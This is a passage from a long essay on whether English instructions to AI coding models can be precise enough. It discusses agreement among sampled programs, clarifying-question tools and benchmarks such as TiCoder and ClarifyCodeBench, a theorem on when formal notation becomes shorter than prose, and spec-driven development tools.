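It is possible to work out how much agreement proves. Let ε be the chance that a new program from the model will behave differently from the ones so far. If the programs are independent draws, the chance that *k* of them all agree is (1 − ε) to the power *k*. Suppose ε is 10 percent. Then 28 programs would all agree 5.2 percent of the time and 29 would agree 4.7 percent of the time. So after 29 agreeing programs, one can say with 95 percent confidence that any other behaviour has at most a 10 percent chance per draw. The general formula, where δ is the risk of error one will accept (here 5 percent), is:

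> *k* = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up

The calculation is the same as for the developer who reads 29 answers looking for a fault, so the number is the same too.

The study usually sampled ten programs per task. Even if all ten agree, the model could still produce a different behaviour up to 26 percent of the time. Lowering this limit to 1 percent takes about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten programs each. A higher temperature makes other readings of the instruction appear sooner, but it helped only a little. For GPT-4.1-mini, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced harmful collapse on the original MBPP from 15.1 to 10.3 percent.

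However many programs agree, the bound describes only what the model is likely to write next, not what the person wanted. If 29 programs in a row return [1,2,3,4] but the shop wants [1,3,4], their agreement shows that the model will hardly ever produce the right list.

This is a serious problem for tools that rely on disagreement between programs. ClarifyGPT, for example, has a model write several programs, runs them, and asks the user a question only if their behaviour differs. When Richter and Papadakis simulated this method with GPT-4.1-mini, it returned a wrong program without asking a question on 11.0 to 49.7 percent of the altered tasks. Other tools, which write many programs and keep the most common kind or treat agreement as a sign that the code is correct, also fail when the programs share a misreading.

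Different models need not share the same habits, but comparing their programs is still a poor way to tell whether a request is clear. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, programs from different models gave different results in 51.0 percent of pairs on one set of clear tasks and 57.3 percent on the ambiguous versions. Most of that disagreement must come from ordinary mistakes.

Asking the models directly whether a description was ambiguous did not help much either. Claude 3.5 flagged 97 percent of the HumanEval descriptions that contained an ambiguous word, but only about half of its warnings were justified. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions, this implies that it also flagged about 94 percent of the clear ones. The models in that study date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling the two apart.

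### When less detail helped

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found cases in which leaving things out helped, despite the risks described so far. They used GPT-5-mini to alter the descriptions of HumanEval's 164 tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems by removing one constraint, replacing exact terms with vaguer ones, or adding typing errors. Ten models then each wrote one program per description at temperature 0.

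Removing a constraint from the task description lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. The difference is mainly because LiveCodeBench descriptions repeat information across the prose, the list of constraints, the description of the input format and the worked samples, so models can often recover a missing detail from another part of the description.

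For example, one of the problems asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The altered version leaves out "distinct positive", which seems to allow five 1s as an answer for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4, with a sum of 5. But the description still includes a sample test that gives the answer for these numbers as 18. That fits 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 and rules out the five 1s, as the missing words did.

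The average score on LiveCodeBench changed little because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With vaguer wording, each model solved about 41 problems it had previously failed and failed about 43 it had previously solved. On HumanEval, losses outnumbered gains by more than two to one.

In the researchers' best example, a program has to find the shortest trip that visits all *N* cities on a map with only one route between any two. The traveller doesn't need to return to the start, so the trip covers every road twice except those on the route from the first city to the last, which it covers once. The shortest trip is therefore twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between any two cities. In the sample, the roads add up to 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Given the full description, a model subtracted the longest single road, which is 4,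 and got 14. When the researchers deleted a line that limited road lengths to a billion, the model subtracted the longest route and got the right answer.

Akli and colleagues think the limit, next to a warning about very large numbers, led the model to use a memorised shortcut that didn't fit the problem. They found other apparent cues like this. In 21 of the 54 cases where removing a constraint helped Claude Sonnet 4, the constraint seemed to have prompted the model to write its input-reading code in the style of a different website. In another case, results improved on a problem about exchanging currencies when the currencies were renamed "resources".

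This is different from Syme's useful generality. Deleting "take the 7:45 train" lets the robot do something that the longer instruction forbade, whereas deleting the limit on road lengths doesn't change the right answer for any of the original inputs. The line was true and perhaps useful to a human programmer, but it happened to mislead the model.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Akli and colleagues stress that 47 problems improved in at least two models without getting worse in any, which they take as a sign that something in the original wording was at fault. But chance alone would produce a lot of overlap among ten models. If each model's gains from vaguer wording had fallen at random on the 1,055 problems, about 58 problems would have improved in two or more models. The actual number was 69. For removed constraints, chance would give about 31, and the actual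 number was 27. Any small change to a prompt can lead a model to write a different program, which will sometimes be correct. The researchers acknowledge that some of the changes may have happened this way and call their study exploratory.

Eight of their ten models were open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini, which one part of the paper lists as GPT-4o-mini. Richter and Papadakis partly repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the underspecified versions of both benchmarks. It lost 5.0 points on HumanEval and 2.3 on LiveCodeBench, so the gap between the two benchmarks remained but was smaller. All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

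### What "precise enough" can mean

Someone who calls an English instruction precise enough may mean that the model usually does what the person wants. This is the right standard for much everyday use. A traveller who asks for a week's itinerary will read it anyway, and can ask for changes if it includes too many museums. Models already meet this standard for many requests, and the evidence on format suggests that they do best where most people want the same thing.

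A company that uses the same instruction to serve thousands of customers also needs the model to do the same thing next month, after an update, or after somebody has edited another part of the prompt. An instruction that is good enough for the traveller can fail for the company, so stating the most important requirements is a reasonable precaution even when the model already seems to meet them.

Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, though, and sometimes a person needs to know that a program is right before relying on it. "Remove duplicates" does well on the first two standards, because the model's usual reading is the one most people want and the model may give it every time. But getting the same program every time doesn't show the shop whether its letters will go to the right customers. A single test would, but somebody at the shop can write it only after noticing that the words can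 mean two things.

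## Reaching precision through conversation

The shop would notice the two meanings at once if somebody asked, "Do you want to keep one copy of each number, or drop every number that repeats?" A good programmer would ask this, and a language model could too. Brooker (2025), in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, builds his case for programming in English on exchanges of this kind. He has three premises:

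1. Almost all programs already start from requirements in natural language.
2. People make these requirements precise by drawing on context and by talking to each other.
3. Language models let the computer join the conversation.

Brooker concludes that natural-language programming can work despite ambiguity, because the specification develops over the whole conversation rather than in a single prompt. He thinks most critics count every correction as a failure because they imagine translating a messy request into a perfect program in one step. In his view, people have always built software through such corrections, and vibe coding is the purest form of that process.

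### How well the premises hold up

Programs usually start in prose, though Brooker mentions exceptions, such as customers who hand over a precise technical standard. This premise proves less than it seems to, because programmers still had to turn the prose into code and found many of the gaps in it that way.

People fill gaps by talking. In one of Brooker's examples, a programmer asks whether a "daily average" should be the mean or the median. The answer matters, because if a shop's four orders today came to 20, 30, 40 and 310 euros, the mean is 100 and the median is 35. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from paid work, using conversations between clients and programmers on Upwork, a freelancing website. Of the requirements that were missing from the client's first request and came up later, on average 69.2 percent came up in the first quarter of the period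 the conversation covered.

It is less clear that a model can do its part in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, the models did 39 percent worse when they received the instructions bit by bit instead of in one message. Models that went wrong tended not to recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a breakdown in communication between user and model instead of a lack of ability, and report a method that makes the drop much smaller. Newer models may also cope better than those of early 2025.

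The comparison suggests an easy remedy. Once the user has settled the requirements through conversation, they can put them all into one message, which is a specification even if it is in English, and start a new conversation with it.

### When a wrong answer looks right

Brooker raises the most serious difficulty himself. Sometimes a wrong answer doesn't look wrong, so nobody realises that another round is needed. Suppose the shop tries its new program on last week's orders, and no customer ordered twice that week. Both readings then give the same list, so the shop accepts the wrong program and the conversation ends.

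He suggests going back to a formal notation for the parts that have to be exact. He also suggests that the system look for contradictions in the requirements, show the user generated tests, or restate its interpretation and ask the user to confirm it. A restatement may not help the shop much, because "I will remove the duplicates from your customer list" is as ambiguous as the request. An example on which the two readings differ would be better.

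### Finding a question worth asking

A computer can look for such examples automatically. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how TiCoder does it:

1. A language model writes many programs for the request, along with many possible tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the person whether the output in the test is right.
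4. It discards every program that contradicts the answer, then repeats the process with the rest.

The score for a test is:

> (smaller of the two groups) / (larger of the two groups)

where one group passes the test and the other fails it. If 50 of 100 programs pass, the score is 1 and the answer will remove half the programs, whichever way it goes. If all 100 pass, the score is 0 and a "yes" teaches the system nothing. With perfectly even splits, seven questions would be enough to narrow 100 programs down to one.

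Lahiri illustrates the method with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." TiCoder asks whether [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], and the user says yes. It also asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2], and the user says no.

To see what these answers do, suppose the model had written four programs:

| Program | Result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
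|---|---|---|
| A: lists each shared number once | [2,3] | [2] |
| B: keeps every item of the first list that is also in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| C: pairs off equal items and lists each pair | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| D: keeps items that match in the same position | [ ] | [2] |

The "yes" removes D, which gives an empty list, and the "no" removes B and C, which give [2,2], so only A is left. TiCoder's scoring rule would put the question about [2,2] first, because it splits the four programs two against two, while the other question splits them three against one. The result is the same in either order.

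If the user had said yes to [2,2], B and C would both have remained candidates, and the system would have needed to ask another question. It could have asked about the lists [2,2] and [2], for which B returns [2,2] and C returns [2].

The two answers still leave much of the intended behavior unspecified. All the lists in the questions are in ascending order, so the user hasn't indicated whether the result should be sorted or follow the order of the first list. A "no" is also weak evidence, because it rules out [2,2] without establishing the correct result. TiCoder has a second mode, in which the user types the correct output. Typing [2] would rule out every program that returns anything else, not just those that return [2,2].

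A question can also fail to rule out any programs. In one exercise, the highest-scoring test used an empty list as input. Of 80 programs, 8 gave the proposed answer, 11 gave a different one and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11. But the exercise's own solution also crashed on an empty list, so the right reply was "undefined", which removes no programs. A real user might still have welcomed the question, as people easily forget about empty lists.

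The method helps less if the model writes only programs that behave alike, as in semantic collapse. TiCoder can still show the user a test. A shop that sees [1,2,3,2,4] turned into [1,2,3,4] can reject the test, which at least shows that none of the programs is right.

### The TiCoder study

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 people. Lahiri later described them all as professional developers, but the original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, and in each task had to find the only one of five programs without bugs. For one task, they received all five programs. For another, they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and for the remaining one, they first typed the expected outputs of two tests. Their answers in these two tasks eliminated some of the programs before they saw the rest.

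| Condition | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All five programs, no tests | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Judged two tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Typed two outputs | 64% | 254 seconds |

Judging tests more than doubled the success rate, a statistically significant difference. Typing outputs also improved the success rate, but not significantly, and the differences in time were not significant either. Participants reported less mental effort with either kind of question.

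One task shows why typing was harder. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to type an answer put 3. This is a little worrying for the method that did best, because people may also agree with a proposed answer when it is wrong. Fakhoury and colleagues doubt that everyone would have caught a proposed 3. A mistaken reply removes every correct program, so they think users need to be able to skip a question.

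The study was small, and its tasks were easier than most real work. The participants also received the intent with the task and could ask the experimenter what a description meant, whereas the people running the shop have nobody who can tell them what they want. Some of the improvement may have come from having only three or four programs to read instead of five.

A larger simulation used the exercises' own solutions to answer the questions, so the simulated user never made a mistake. On the MBPP exercises, GPT-4's first choice of program was right 67.1 percent of the time without questions, 81.6 percent after one yes-or-no question and 83.7 percent after five. Putting all the exercise's tests in the prompt gave 80.9 percent. One well-chosen question therefore gave about the same accuracy as a full set of tests, which someone would have had to write, although TiCoder also had 100 programs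 to choose from.

### Whether models ask

TiCoder is built to ask questions, but in an ordinary conversation the model has to decide whether a request needs one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this in *ClarifyCodeBench*. They took 419 programming-competition problems and deleted one, two or three pieces of information from each. For example, "Output the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B, which give 25 and 7 when A is 2 and B is 3. For each deletion, they wrote a key question and its answer.

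A model could either ask one question or write the program. If its question matched a key question, it received the answer and could ask another question. Otherwise, it was told that the point was not ambiguous. The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average.

The key-question score in the table below is higher when a model asks the key questions early. A key question counts 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes third. The score is the total divided by the best possible total for the number of questions asked. If a task has two gaps and a model asks one good question and then a useless one, it scores 1/1.63, or 0.61. A model that asks only the good question scores 1, even though it has missed the other gap.

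| Model | Questions per task | Key-question score | Correct with full description | Correct after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 47.5% | 27.7% |

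Most of the models asked too few questions. Gemini asked more than necessary, but often about the wrong things. When a task had two gaps, no model asked about both in more than 8 percent of cases. Claude asked slightly fewer questions and wrote fewer correct programs when it was allowed to reason at length before replying.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they are, because some of the shortened descriptions are still clear. In one printed example, the task is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. Fang and colleagues deleted a sample showing that ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model produced ABCCBA. The description still asks for the shortest palindrome, so this was an ordinary mistake, not a failure to ask for clarification. In another example, the model started with an empty stack of cards even though the description still said there were 100.

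Models are much more likely to ask questions when told to. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) told eleven models and coding tools to ask about anything unclear instead of guessing. They had GPT-4o rewrite 750 programming tasks in three ways. One version left out the goal, so that "return the sum of all even numbers" became "process them". Another left out constraints, and the third replaced exact words with vague ones, such as "sort" with "organize". Three engineers checked the rewritten tasks and discarded or revised about 12 percent. A script then played the user and answered questions that contained the right keywords.

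| Model or tool | Missing details recovered | Average turn at which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider (an editing tool) with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 |

The best results are far above those in ClarifyCodeBench, but the tests differ in more than the instruction to ask. Hardly anyone could miss that "Write a function to process them" is incomplete. The paper's more detailed results also call for caution, because two tables that are supposed to report different measures contain identical numbers.

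Neither test shows what models do when nobody mentions asking questions, which is how most people use them. Models would presumably ask less in that case. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces complaints from two users whose models guessed wrong and spent a lot of time and money building on the guess.

### Larger projects

Asking clarifying questions matters more on a large project, where a wrong guess at the start can affect everything built on it. If an agent delivers the wrong software, it may have misunderstood the client, or understood the request but written bad code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores requirement clarification, planning, and code generation separately for agents that fix reported problems in existing software.

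The SWE-Clar study separates them too, using much newer models. Li and colleagues made 100 tasks from real Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a client, played by a language model that knew the full requirements. The agent got no more help after that. One copy of it built the software, while another answered questions about what the client wanted.

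GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 percent on understanding and producing software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0 percent and completed 63 tasks, and the weakest of the nine models completed 39. Models that understood better also tended to produce better software (a correlation of 0.89), although a more capable model would probably be better at both anyway. A model with an understanding score of 87.5 percent can also fail more projects than one might expect, because each project had about five of these requirements and one mistake was enough to fail it.

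This is good evidence that current agents can get most of what they need from a conversation. However, the researchers had told the agents to ask about important details, and the client was unusually helpful. Its requirements were exact and never changed, and a second model checked its replies for accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tested models on 341 games, small apps and websites, using less ideal clients that were also played by language models. They based the clients' behaviour on records of real developers talking to coding agents. Expert clients gave the models the information they needed in a few exchanges. Vague clients kept talking but revealed little, and other clients changed their requirements in later rounds. Asking questions still improved both the written requirements and the software. But the models that were best at asking did not always write the best requirements, so they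 must have lost or misunderstood some of what the clients told them.

### What a question costs

Every question takes some of the user's time. Whether it is worth asking depends on the chance *p* that the model's guess is wrong, the loss *L* if it is, and the cost *c* of answering:

> ask if *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the shop wants the less common reading, and that writing to the wrong customers would cost it 400 euros. Guessing then costs 0.05 × 400 = 20 euros on average. A few seconds of somebody's time is worth much less than that, so the model should ask. If the program is a weekend project and the mistake takes two minutes to fix, guessing wastes six seconds on average, and the model may as well guess.

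*p* and *L* are hard to estimate. A model that misses the second reading will estimate *p* as zero, and it often lacks the information about the program's purpose that it needs to estimate *L*. Comparing many programs, as TiCoder does, gives a rough estimate of *p*, but Lahiri points out that this takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. A project also has many gaps, and a user who has to answer fifty questions before seeing any results will probably stop reading the questions carefully. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes training models to ask better questions about software tasks, partly to reduce the effort required of users.

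People sometimes don't know what they want until they try it. Someone who wants a website, for example, may have to scroll through a page before they know whether the menu should stay visible. Haldar describes this kind of finding out by trying, and Brooker's loop suits it well because the person can see what is wrong. Asking in advance is better when the fault would be invisible or, as with the shop's letters, hard to undo.

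### Formality that comes out of the conversation

When the user in Lahiri's example says that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], they approve a test, which is a small formal specification. Their "no" is also a specification, since it rules out [2,2] as the result for the other two lists. The user has not written code or learned any notation, but a computer can now check every future version of the program against both answers. TiCoder returns the approved tests with the program so that these checks don't depend on the conversation, which is easily lost.

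Even answers in plain words often get their precision from a formal definition. "Median" settles the question about the daily average only because mathematicians have defined the term and the programmer can look it up. Brooker notes that once people have agreed on a meaning for "average", they can use the word in later requests without explaining it again. A team that does this over time builds up a small technical language.

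Conversation mostly changes who writes formal statements and when they are needed. The system proposes exact statements where there seems to be a doubt, and the person accepts or rejects them, so nobody has to specify everything in advance. Brooker similarly expects programming to remain a conversation with an "occasional descent into mathematical precision". Dijkstra would probably object that a person who only says yes or no misses the thinking that comes from writing the statement. The participants who accepted 0 but would have typed 3 lend some support to this objection.

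A question is also worth asking only if the person can judge the answer. Suppose a system asked an engineer whether a Paxos acceptor that has accepted proposal 100 may later accept proposal 1. Experts have got this wrong for years, so even a confident answer would be worth little. But anyone at the bank can say whether two servers may execute different commands at the same point in the sequence. If they say no, that answer is an exact requirement, and a model checker can search for a sequence of messages that violates it.

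## When prose becomes longer than notation

A yes-or-no answer settles a point that somebody has thought to raise. The other way to make a request precise is to write more of it down at the start, and it is tempting to think that prose will become as exact as code if the writer only adds enough detail. In principle this is true. "Return the numbers that occur exactly once in the list, in their original order" takes 14 words and leaves almost nothing to guess. A Python programmer can write the same thing like this:

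```python
[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

The code is shorter, but the difference hardly matters for a single line. How quickly the prose and the code each get longer matters more when a program has hundreds of such details.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, and they support this with a theorem about cost. They are replying to people such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in 2025 that there was a new programming language called "human".

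### Task specificity

Wagner and colleagues measure a task's specificity by how far it narrows down the possible outputs, in bits. Each bit halves the possibilities. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely designs for a label, and a shop would accept any of 64 of them. The task then has a specificity of log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 64 = 10 − 6 = 4 bits. The specificity would be 10 bits if the shop would accept only one design, and 0 if it would accept any.

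The general definition also covers outputs that are not equally likely. The person has an output *Y* in mind, and the machine produces an output *Ŷ*. The specificity σ is the least information that *Ŷ* can carry about *Y* while being acceptable with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowed probability of failure.

### The crossover

There are then two ways to get the output. The person can describe it in natural language and have a model produce it, or write it directly in a formal language, such as program code. Wagner and colleagues take length as the measure of cost:

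> length in prose ≥ σ + Δ
>
> length in notation = *H* + *R*

*H* is the average number of bits needed to single out one output from everything people might have in mind (10 for the labels). *R* is the redundancy of the notation, the length it adds beyond that minimum. Δ is the "translation gap", the extra length from describing one narrow kind of thing in a language that must cover every subject. For example, most bananas in pictures are yellow, but people seldom write "yellow banana", so common English phrases are a poor match for what pictures contain. Wagner and colleagues prove that the average gap grows as the subjects a language must cover differ more from each other.

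The two lengths meet at the crossover:

> σ\* = *H* + *R* − Δ

Prose can be shorter than notation for tasks less specific than σ\*, but not for other tasks. With the made-up values *H* = 100, *R* = 20 and Δ = 50, the crossover is at 70 bits. Even below the crossover, prose is not guaranteed to be shorter, because σ + Δ is only a lower limit on its length and real prose is wordier. No task can be more specific than *H*, so tasks can reach the crossover only if *R* is smaller than Δ, meaning that the notation wastes less than English does.

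### Images, music and code

Images are the main case study. A colour picture of 250 by 250 pixels can take 2^1,500,000 forms. A character from a 32-letter alphabet carries 5 bits, so a text that picks out one of these pictures needs at least 300,000 characters, about as many as a novel. This minimum applies to every kind of text. An uncompressed image file holds the same 1.5 million bits, but a photographer can produce it without typing.

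Wagner and colleagues also cite records, collected by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend in 2023, of people using the image generator Midjourney. Over repeated attempts, users' prompts became longer and more complex, and drifted towards "magic words" such as "4k" and "artstation", which improve the picture regardless of their ordinary meaning. Wagner and colleagues see the longer prompts as a move towards higher specificity and the magic words as a way to shrink the translation gap. Both readings are plausible, but the records don't show how much work the same users would have needed to draw the pictures themselves.

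In music, "relaxing piano music" is an efficient request because many pieces satisfy it, but someone who wants particular notes will do better with a score. In programming, "make a bar chart of sales data" is enough when the details hardly matter, but production software also has to handle rare cases, errors and attacks. With text, by contrast, a few bullet points can be quicker to write than the finished prose. These examples fit the theorem, but they don't measure the point at which prose becomes longer than notation.

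### What a defender of prose can deny

The theorem's most important assumption is that the notation has to spell out the whole output. Wagner and colleagues treat the program itself as the formal description, so its length is the same however few details the person cares about. But the two `assert` lines in the duplicates example are also formal, and they leave the order of the result open. The theorem therefore compares describing a program in English with writing the program, and doesn't cover the choice between English and a partial formal specification.

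Partial specifications can take very little work to write. *The Specification Spectrum*, an article hosted by Imperial College London, gives a test for sorting programs that requires each item to be no larger than the next. A computer then runs the test on thousands of random lists. The test is only a few lines long, partly because it doesn't check that the sorted list still contains the original items. According to the same article, a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often much longer and harder to write than the application itself, so a defender of prose can fairly say that precise notation can take a lot of work too.

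The condition that *R* is smaller than Δ is also doubtful for programming. Wagner and colleagues base it on their intuition that specialised languages suit their subjects better than English does. This is surely right for music notation, but programmers write a lot of predictable code, and Wagner and colleagues mention evidence that some formal languages are more redundant than English.

Comparing lengths ignores the effort of learning the notation. Under Wagner and colleagues' own formula, that effort can eliminate the crossover, although they think it may raise the crossover but should not eliminate it. If learning takes effort equivalent to *K* bits, the crossover moves to *H* + *R* + *K* − Δ, and once *K* is larger than Δ − *R*, no task is specific enough to reach it. *K* is very large for a non-programmer who wants one small tool, while a professional can spread it over a career.

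The proof also counts the full translation gap against prose even when the description conveys only a few bits. That seems too much for "relaxing piano music", which isn't meant to describe a complete piece. Counting only part of the gap would move the crossover towards the most specific tasks but not remove it.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the person writes one description and gets one output. Wagner and colleagues think that trial and error makes prose longer, because users repeat themselves and add emphasis, and sometimes it does. But a one-word answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can convey a full bit of information. This takes less writing than either prose or notation, though the user also has to read the question.

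Only a modest claim remains: sufficiently exact requests will be shorter in notation than in prose when a good notation exists and the person already knows it. Wagner and colleagues recommend mixing prose and notation.

### An illustration in words

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much the crossover depends on what the model does. Suppose prose takes 3 words for each bit of specificity, while notation takes 40 words of preparation, such as definitions, and then 1 word per bit. Unlike in the theorem, the notation can be partial, so its length rises with specificity. The two are equally long when 3*b* = 40 + *b*, which gives *b* = 20 bits and 60 words each.

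Now suppose the model supplies 10 bits of convention without being asked, such as the usual date format and a sensible error message. The writer of prose only has to pay for the rest:

| Specificity | Prose | Notation | Prose, with 10 bits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 45 words | 55 words | 15 words |
| 20 bits | 60 words | 60 words | 30 words |
| 35 bits | 105 words | 75 words | 75 words |
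| 50 bits | 150 words | 90 words | 120 words |

The crossover moves from 20 bits to 35. If the model instead supplied half of the bits in every task, the crossover would move to 80. If it supplied two thirds, prose would be shorter than notation at any level of specificity.

A model can also write the preparation for the notation. If that reduces the 40 words to 10 and the model doesn't help with the prose, the crossover drops to 5 bits. Better models therefore don't necessarily favour prose, because they reduce the effort of writing both prose and notation.

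Leaving conventions unstated saves words only if the writer can rely on the model's defaults. The rate of 3 words per bit is also unlikely to stay constant, since models follow long lists of requirements less reliably and, as Syme warns, extra detail can rule out behaviour the person would have liked.

### A specification that reads like code

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez looks at a real case in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). OpenAI published a prose specification for Symphony, a program that manages coding agents, and invited people to have an agent build it in any programming language. Much of the document turned out to be lists of database fields, pseudocode and formulas. The rule for how long to wait before retrying after a failure, slightly shortened, is:

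```
delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), max)
```

The delay is in milliseconds, so it starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time. By default *max* is five minutes, which cuts the sixth delay from 320 seconds to 300. In English this becomes "Wait ten seconds after the first failure, double the wait after each further failure, and never wait more than five minutes." The sentence is clear and perhaps easier to read, but it takes 21 words.

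Gonzalez concludes that prose precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. The length of Symphony's specification is partly evidence against this, since it is only a sixth of the size of OpenAI's own implementation. But the specification may be too short. When Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs, and even after fixes it ran without making progress on a request to create an empty repository. This was one attempt in a fairly uncommon language, so the fault may lie with the model. Gonzalez adds that most programs for reading YAML, a common data format, don't fully conform to its very detailed specification. This suggests that some failures would remain even if Symphony's specification were much more detailed.

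### Spec-driven development

Symphony is an extreme case of spec-driven development, in which a structured specification, usually in prose, comes before the code. One motive is that in vibe coding the intent "is lost with the session" (*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, 2026), so colleagues cannot review it and later agents cannot read it. A written specification avoids this, and an agent can help draft it in minutes.

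*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) proposes a rival to two well-known tools, Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, and describes how each works. In Kiro, the work goes through three text documents, covering requirements, design and tasks. Spec Kit starts with a "constitution" for the whole project, then moves from a specification to a plan to a list of tasks. It produces about eight files for each specification, with long checklists. According to the paper, neither tool keeps the documents tied to the code for long, because Kiro's are deleted after the feature ships and Spec Kit makes a new branch of the project for each change.

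According to *AfterVibe* (2026), Kiro words its requirements in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a small set of sentence templates. In the style of EARS, the shop might write:

- When a sale is complete, the system shall email the customer a receipt.
- If the customer has no email address, then the system shall print the receipt.

The templates require the writer to state when each rule applies, which should help with the conditional requirements that people tend to forget. But they don't make the writer define the words in the rule. "When the shop uploads a list, the system shall remove duplicates" is valid EARS, but it leaves "duplicates" undefined, so the shop could still get the wrong list.

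This is the weakness Lahiri means when he calls such specifications "informal and uncheckable". A person can review the documents and an agent can work through the checklists, but both have to interpret the prose. A model can turn the requirements into tests, but somebody then has to check that the tests match the prose. Lahiri regards formal specifications as a complement to these tools, which is fair, since a document that colleagues can read and dispute is worth having even if no machine can check it.

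There is little evidence about the tools themselves. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) added steps to a Spec Kit workflow that check each stage against the existing code. Over 128 runs, this raised quality scores given by a language model by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the study only compares two versions of spec-driven development with each other. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports an uncontrolled four-month trial of Spec Kit with 14 engineers.

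### Comparisons with plain prompting

Onagh and Nayebi (2026) ran a better test in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave each of 72 people one of two short, incomplete task descriptions. One was for a function that suggests meeting times within "typical working hours". Everyone used ChatGPT-4o. A third prompted it however they liked. Another third first filled in a light template, with headings such as goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The rest first filled in a longer template, which also covered rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and ways of breaking ties.

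Each program was then run on 33 hidden tests. Compared with free prompting, the light template reduced failures by 8.7 percent and the long one by 47.2 percent. Participants who did not have to spell out these obligations also overestimated their code's performance by about 23 percentage points.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of the long template, because the template's headings closely match the categories into which Onagh and Nayebi sorted the hidden tests, and so pointed people towards what the tests would check. The tests also relied on the researchers' view of plausible rules, so they measured how well participants anticipated sensible requirements rather than how well they conveyed their own wishes. Even so, the prose specifications nearly halved the failures. Dijkstra credited formal notation with making people think, and a list of good questions in English seems to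 have some of the same effect.

In *Skeleton Coding* (2026), Golatkar, Achille and colleagues found a larger role for notation. They compared specifications of what a program should do, such as tests, with specifications that also fix its structure. Their "skeleton" is a code-like outline that names the program's data types and functions and states conditions for each function, but leaves the function bodies empty. Specifying structure raised the average pass rate from 72 to 89 percent on one benchmark and from 29.0 to 74.2 percent on the other. Specifying only behaviour added at most 9.4 points. Skeletons also did better than prose design documents, although too much detail made smaller models less accurate.

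Part of the explanation is that naming a program's parts lets us test them separately. Golatkar and colleagues consider a program with *n* stages, each of which reads one bit and passes one bit to the next. In the worst case, testing only the final output requires trying all 2^*n* inputs, while testing each stage separately requires only 4*n* tests. For ten stages, that is 1,024 tests compared with 40. The worst case requires errors that appear for only one input, so ordinary programs should need far fewer tests.

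A skeleton states intent and also tells the agent how to organise the program. Someone who can't program would struggle to write one.

### English with fixed rules

For such people, a notation that looks like English may be more useful. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed one for Ansible, a system for setting up and managing many computers from a central machine called the controller. Each sentence in their notation consists mostly of a verb, a thing and some details, for example:

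```
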